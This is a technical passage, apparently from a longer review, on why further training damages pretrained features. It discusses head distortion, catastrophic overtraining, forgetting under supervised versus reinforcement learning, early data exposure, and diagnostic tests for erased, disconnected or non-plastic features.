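The added data work around the problem by stating many of the missing conclusions outright, so success doesn't show that one gradient update now spreads to every use of a fact. This remedy is closer to training Park's model on Atlantis in several tasks at once, and Park's results suggest that the choice of tasks would matter. Lampinen and colleagues measured only answers, so they can't tell whether the fine-tuned facts were stored outside a shared representation or inside one that the model failed to use when answering the reversed questions. Fitting a probe to facts from pretraining and applying it to the new ones, as Park did with Atlantis, could help distinguish these two possibilities.

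## When does further training damage pretrained features?

Park's model failed to fit new cities into its map, but the old map remained intact. In other cases, further training makes a model worse at things it could already do, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One of the simplest explanations comes from research on image classifiers.

### How a random output layer distorts features

To adapt a pretrained network to a classification task, developers often replace its output layer with a new one, called a head, that starts with random weights. They can then train only the head or fine-tune the whole network. Fine-tuning the whole network is usually more accurate on test images similar to the training images. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it can be less accurate than training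 only the head when the test images differ from the training images.

They explain this with a two-layer linear model. A matrix B turns the input x into features Bx, and the head v turns the features into a prediction, v·Bx. If the correct output is y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

2 (v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

Let u be a direction perpendicular to every training input x. Then xᵀu = 0, so no update changes Bu, the features of u. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of the training inputs but not those of inputs along u. The same head is applied to both, although it has adapted only to the changed features.

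Suppose pretraining has produced a single feature, x₁ + x₂, which the head multiplies by a weight v, and the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂). All the training inputs lie along the first axis. Training the head alone raises v to 2, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning everything from v = 0 raises v and the feature's weight on x₁ together. With very small steps, the square of that weight minus the square of v stays at 1, so training ends when their product reaches 2, with v at about 1.25 and the weight at about 1.60. The feature is now about 1.6x₁ + x₂, so the model correctly outputs 2 for (1, 0) but outputs about 1.25 instead of 2 for (0, 1).

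Stopping early wouldn't help, because v never reaches 2 during training. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the error on inputs outside the training directions stays above a fixed bound at every step. The bound is higher when the initial head is further from the ideal one, and lower when the pretrained features are less accurate.

The remedy is to train the head first and then the whole network. In the example, the second stage would start from v = 2, where the training error is zero, so the gradient would be zero and the feature wouldn't change. The proof covers only perfect pretrained features. With imperfect ones, some error remains after the head is trained, and the features still change.

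Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on six image datasets and ten test sets that differed from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

| Method | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the head, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat head-only training on two of the ten test sets, both close copies of the original data. It also did better on different images when the pretrained network was weaker, by 71% to 66% on one dataset.

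The evidence for the mechanism is less clear than the accuracy results. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of images similar to the training data by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of different images by 0.0167. The linear model predicts no movement for inputs perpendicular to the training data. Images of new animals surely overlap with the training images, so some movement is expected, but such a small difference between the two distances is weak evidence that the mismatch causes the whole loss of accuracy. Training the head first made both distances at least 17 times smaller.

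This account applies only partly to language models. A reward model or classifier built on a language model usually gets a new head, but chat training keeps the pretrained token vectors, so there is no random head to distort the features. Chat training can still cause forgetting, and the pretrained weights themselves may be part of the reason.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

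In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. It did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

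The decline began at about 2.5 trillion training tokens in OLMo-1B, but 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no decline at up to 3 trillion. OLMo-1B had by then been trained on about 2,500 tokens per parameter, compared with at most about 430 for the larger models. If the onset depends on this ratio, which the experiments didn't test, a 7-billion-parameter model would begin to decline at roughly 17.5 trillion tokens.

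The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run, so they were also saved at different learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, which raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) more in models with longer pretraining. Beyond a certain point, this growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement in the base model, so more pretraining made the noisy model worse.

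Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. In practice, developers choose the learning rate that works best for the new task, and a lower rate can prevent some of the damage. Even with the best rate for each task, extending pretraining eventually worsened a 30-million-parameter model's perplexity on web text for four of the six tasks tested, and its perplexity on the new task for two of the six.

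A linear network again suggests why. It learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If noise with standard deviation γ then disturbs the weights, the new feature also adds a loss of 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of dimensions. The net change is

σ (2dγ² − σ)

With 100 dimensions and γ = 0.05, the term 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the noisy model's loss by 3, but a feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. A network learns its weak features late in pretraining, so longer pretraining eventually adds features that raise the loss under noise.

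This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that more pretraining data made the leading singular vectors steadier in a small image model, because Yu and colleagues measured how far the vectors turn, while Springer and colleagues measured how much the loss rises. In the linear theory of fine-tuning, the old and new tasks have the same singular vectors, and training changes only the singular values. Even so, the damage to the original task grows with the number of features the network has learned. Measuring both quantities on OLMo-1B's public checkpoints would show whether a real language model can also forget more while its singular vectors stay steady.

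### Forgetting under supervised and reinforcement learning

The choice of training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, trying dozens of settings each for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They then tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left scores on these benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them much more at the same accuracy on the new task. On the science questions, supervised fine-tuning had the same trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

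The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the starting model's answers. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the new task's questions x:

average over x of Σ_y π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the starting model π₀ gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. Training could produce a model π that gives a wrong answer only 2% of the time and still gives A three times as often as B, for a divergence KL(π₀‖π) of about 0.30 nats. It could also produce a model that gives B 96% of the time and A 2%, for a divergence of about 2.19 nats. Both trained models are right 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it reweights the answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning can lead to the second if the training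 data contain only B.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in a small image network trained to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (even or odd). They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods, compared with at most 58% for measures of weight change and 55% for change in activations. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

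Further experiments changed the divergence directly. In the digit task, supervised fine-tuning on correct labels calculated to move the network least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language model, training only on the model's own correct answers to the science questions worked much like GRPO, while a preference method that used other models' right and wrong answers behaved like ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers, not from penalising wrong ones.

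Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof measures closeness using the divergence with π and π₀ swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the digit task. Real networks also don't meet all of the proof's conditions. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task harms old abilities.

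Damage to pretrained features is one possible reason that models forget during further training. In models with similar accuracy on the new task, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, as measured by a nearest-neighbour version of CKA on random Wikipedia paragraphs. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning disturbs the arrangement of the activations less. The measure ignores rotations, so it doesn't show whether the feature directions stayed the same. Movement away from the starting model also doesn't fully explain forgetting, because in the digit task, different methods caused different amounts of forgetting for the same amount of movement.

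### Does mathematical training help or harm other abilities?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar contrast in a larger model. They compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other subjects more reliably. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base in different ways on the same set of mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with or without its long reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers.

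To measure internal change, the activations were projected onto their two main directions and averaged over texts and layers. The shift is the distance between this average and the base model's. The table gives the average score on each of three groups of four benchmarks, and the shift for the last group, which covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks | Shift on non-reasoning tasks |
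|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | – |
| Supervised, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| Supervised, no long reasoning | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 | 113.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 36.9 |

(The paper prints 45.2 and 60.0 for the last two models on other reasoning, but the individual scores average 44.1 and 51.0.)

The reinforcement learning model did best on all three groups of tasks. It improved on the base model in tasks unrelated to reasoning, where both supervised models got much worse. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to greater internal drift under supervised fine-tuning. Their figures for mathematics fit this explanation, with a shift of 8.5 for reinforcement learning and about 20 for the supervised models. But drift explains the results poorly on the non-reasoning tasks, where the forgetting occurred. The supervised model trained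 on long reasoning drifted hardly any further than the reinforcement learning model but scored 32 points lower, and the other supervised model drifted three times as far but lost less.

The measure of representation shift may overstate damage to features because it tracks only the average activation. Adding the same vector to every activation would count as a large shift even if all the features survived. Some of the drop in test scores may also have causes other than damaged features. On HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up information, the long-reasoning model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected format. The base model may have done so too, but less often.

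### Showing the model later data early

Developers can also try to prevent forgetting. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* tests this by training models with 135 million or 1 billion parameters first on web text, then on a smaller specialised dataset, such as texts about music, and finally on unrelated data, such as texts about chemistry. It measures how much the models retain from the music texts after the chemistry training. In some runs, the pretraining text also included up to one full copy of the music data. For the smaller model, that was at most 300 million tokens alongside nearly 9 billion tokens of web text.

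Early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music immediately after the second stage, because every model trained on music until it stopped improving. After the last stage, on chemistry, the models with early exposure had forgotten less, so a developer who tested them only before that stage would have missed the benefit.

Those models had also seen more music data in total, so the researchers ran a second test in which every model saw each music text exactly once, either during pretraining or afterwards. Saving all the music for the second stage gave the best immediate result, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better retention after the chemistry training.

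Early exposure let the 135-million-parameter models retain more of what they learned in the second stage for the same performance on the final task, across a wide range of settings and in all four combinations of datasets. This mostly held at 1 billion parameters too. When the second stage used the instruction dataset FLAN, early exposure didn't noticeably improve the trade-off at that size, though it still helped the model retain its performance on web text.

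The proposed explanation extends the linear model in which a feature that starts at zero strength stays there. Some features are useful in all three stages at the same strength, while others are shared but needed at different strengths. Specialised features respond only to inputs found in the second-stage data, here music. Without early exposure to music, these features never form, so the model can learn about music only by changing the strengths of shared features. If a shared feature needs a strength of 3 for music and 1 for chemistry, later training on chemistry pulls it back down and undoes the gain. With early exposure, the model can store part of what it learns about music in specialised features, which chemistry training doesn't change because chemistry texts produce no gradient for them.

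Training doesn't change features for inputs outside its data, which explains both this protection and the damage in Kumar and colleagues' model. The results differ because of the output layer. In Kumar and colleagues' model, the features share one head, so training on some inputs changes the model's outputs for all the others. In the early-exposure theory, each feature has its own output direction and changes independently. Real networks probably lie in between. The experiments measured only losses, so they don't show whether specialised features formed.

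An experiment on a larger model provides some indirect evidence. It trained an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B on chemistry and measured how much the model forgot of 50,000 instruction examples. The model forgot about four times less on examples that the base model could already predict easily than on unfamiliar ones with a similar loss before the chemistry training. Familiar examples may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that early exposure protected them.

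### Erased, disconnected or unable to learn

Lower scores after further training can mean that the training erased the features an old task needs. The features may instead survive while the later layers stop using them properly, as in Kumar and colleagues' linear example, where the feature for the input (0, 1) kept its old value and only the head was wrong for it. The features may also survive in a network that has become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

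According to Springer and colleagues, most research on loss of plasticity has used small models and datasets or reinforcement learning. Explanations include larger weights, a more sharply curved loss, features that span fewer dimensions and, in work by Dohare and colleagues, inactive features. In many networks, a unit that outputs zero for every input also receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it.

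Catastrophic overtraining only partly overlaps with loss of plasticity. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pretraining made the model forget more of its old abilities, but its score on the new visual task kept improving, so it could still learn. The instruction-tuning result is closer to loss of plasticity, because the score on the new task fell too.

Three tests together can tell these outcomes apart.

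| Outcome | Refitted probe for the old feature | Retraining only the later layers on the old task | Learning a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features erased | Fails | Little or no recovery | Normal |
| Features disconnected | Works | Quick recovery | Normal |
| Loss of plasticity | Works | May be slow | Worse than an earlier checkpoint |

The linear probe should first work on the original model. If it fails on the new model, that model may still represent the property nonlinearly. In the retraining test, the researcher has to freeze every layer up to the probed layer, or the training could rebuild an erased feature. A model that never had the ability should get the same retraining, to show how much of the recovery is new learning. For the new task, the researcher should tune the learning rate separately for each model, because a rate that suits one checkpoint can damage another.

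More than one outcome can occur in the same model. A lower score may also have a simpler cause, which is worth checking for before running any of these tests. For example, Huan and colleagues' supervised model might recover much of its HaluEval score if the prompt included a few examples of the expected answer format, in which case its features may not have been damaged.
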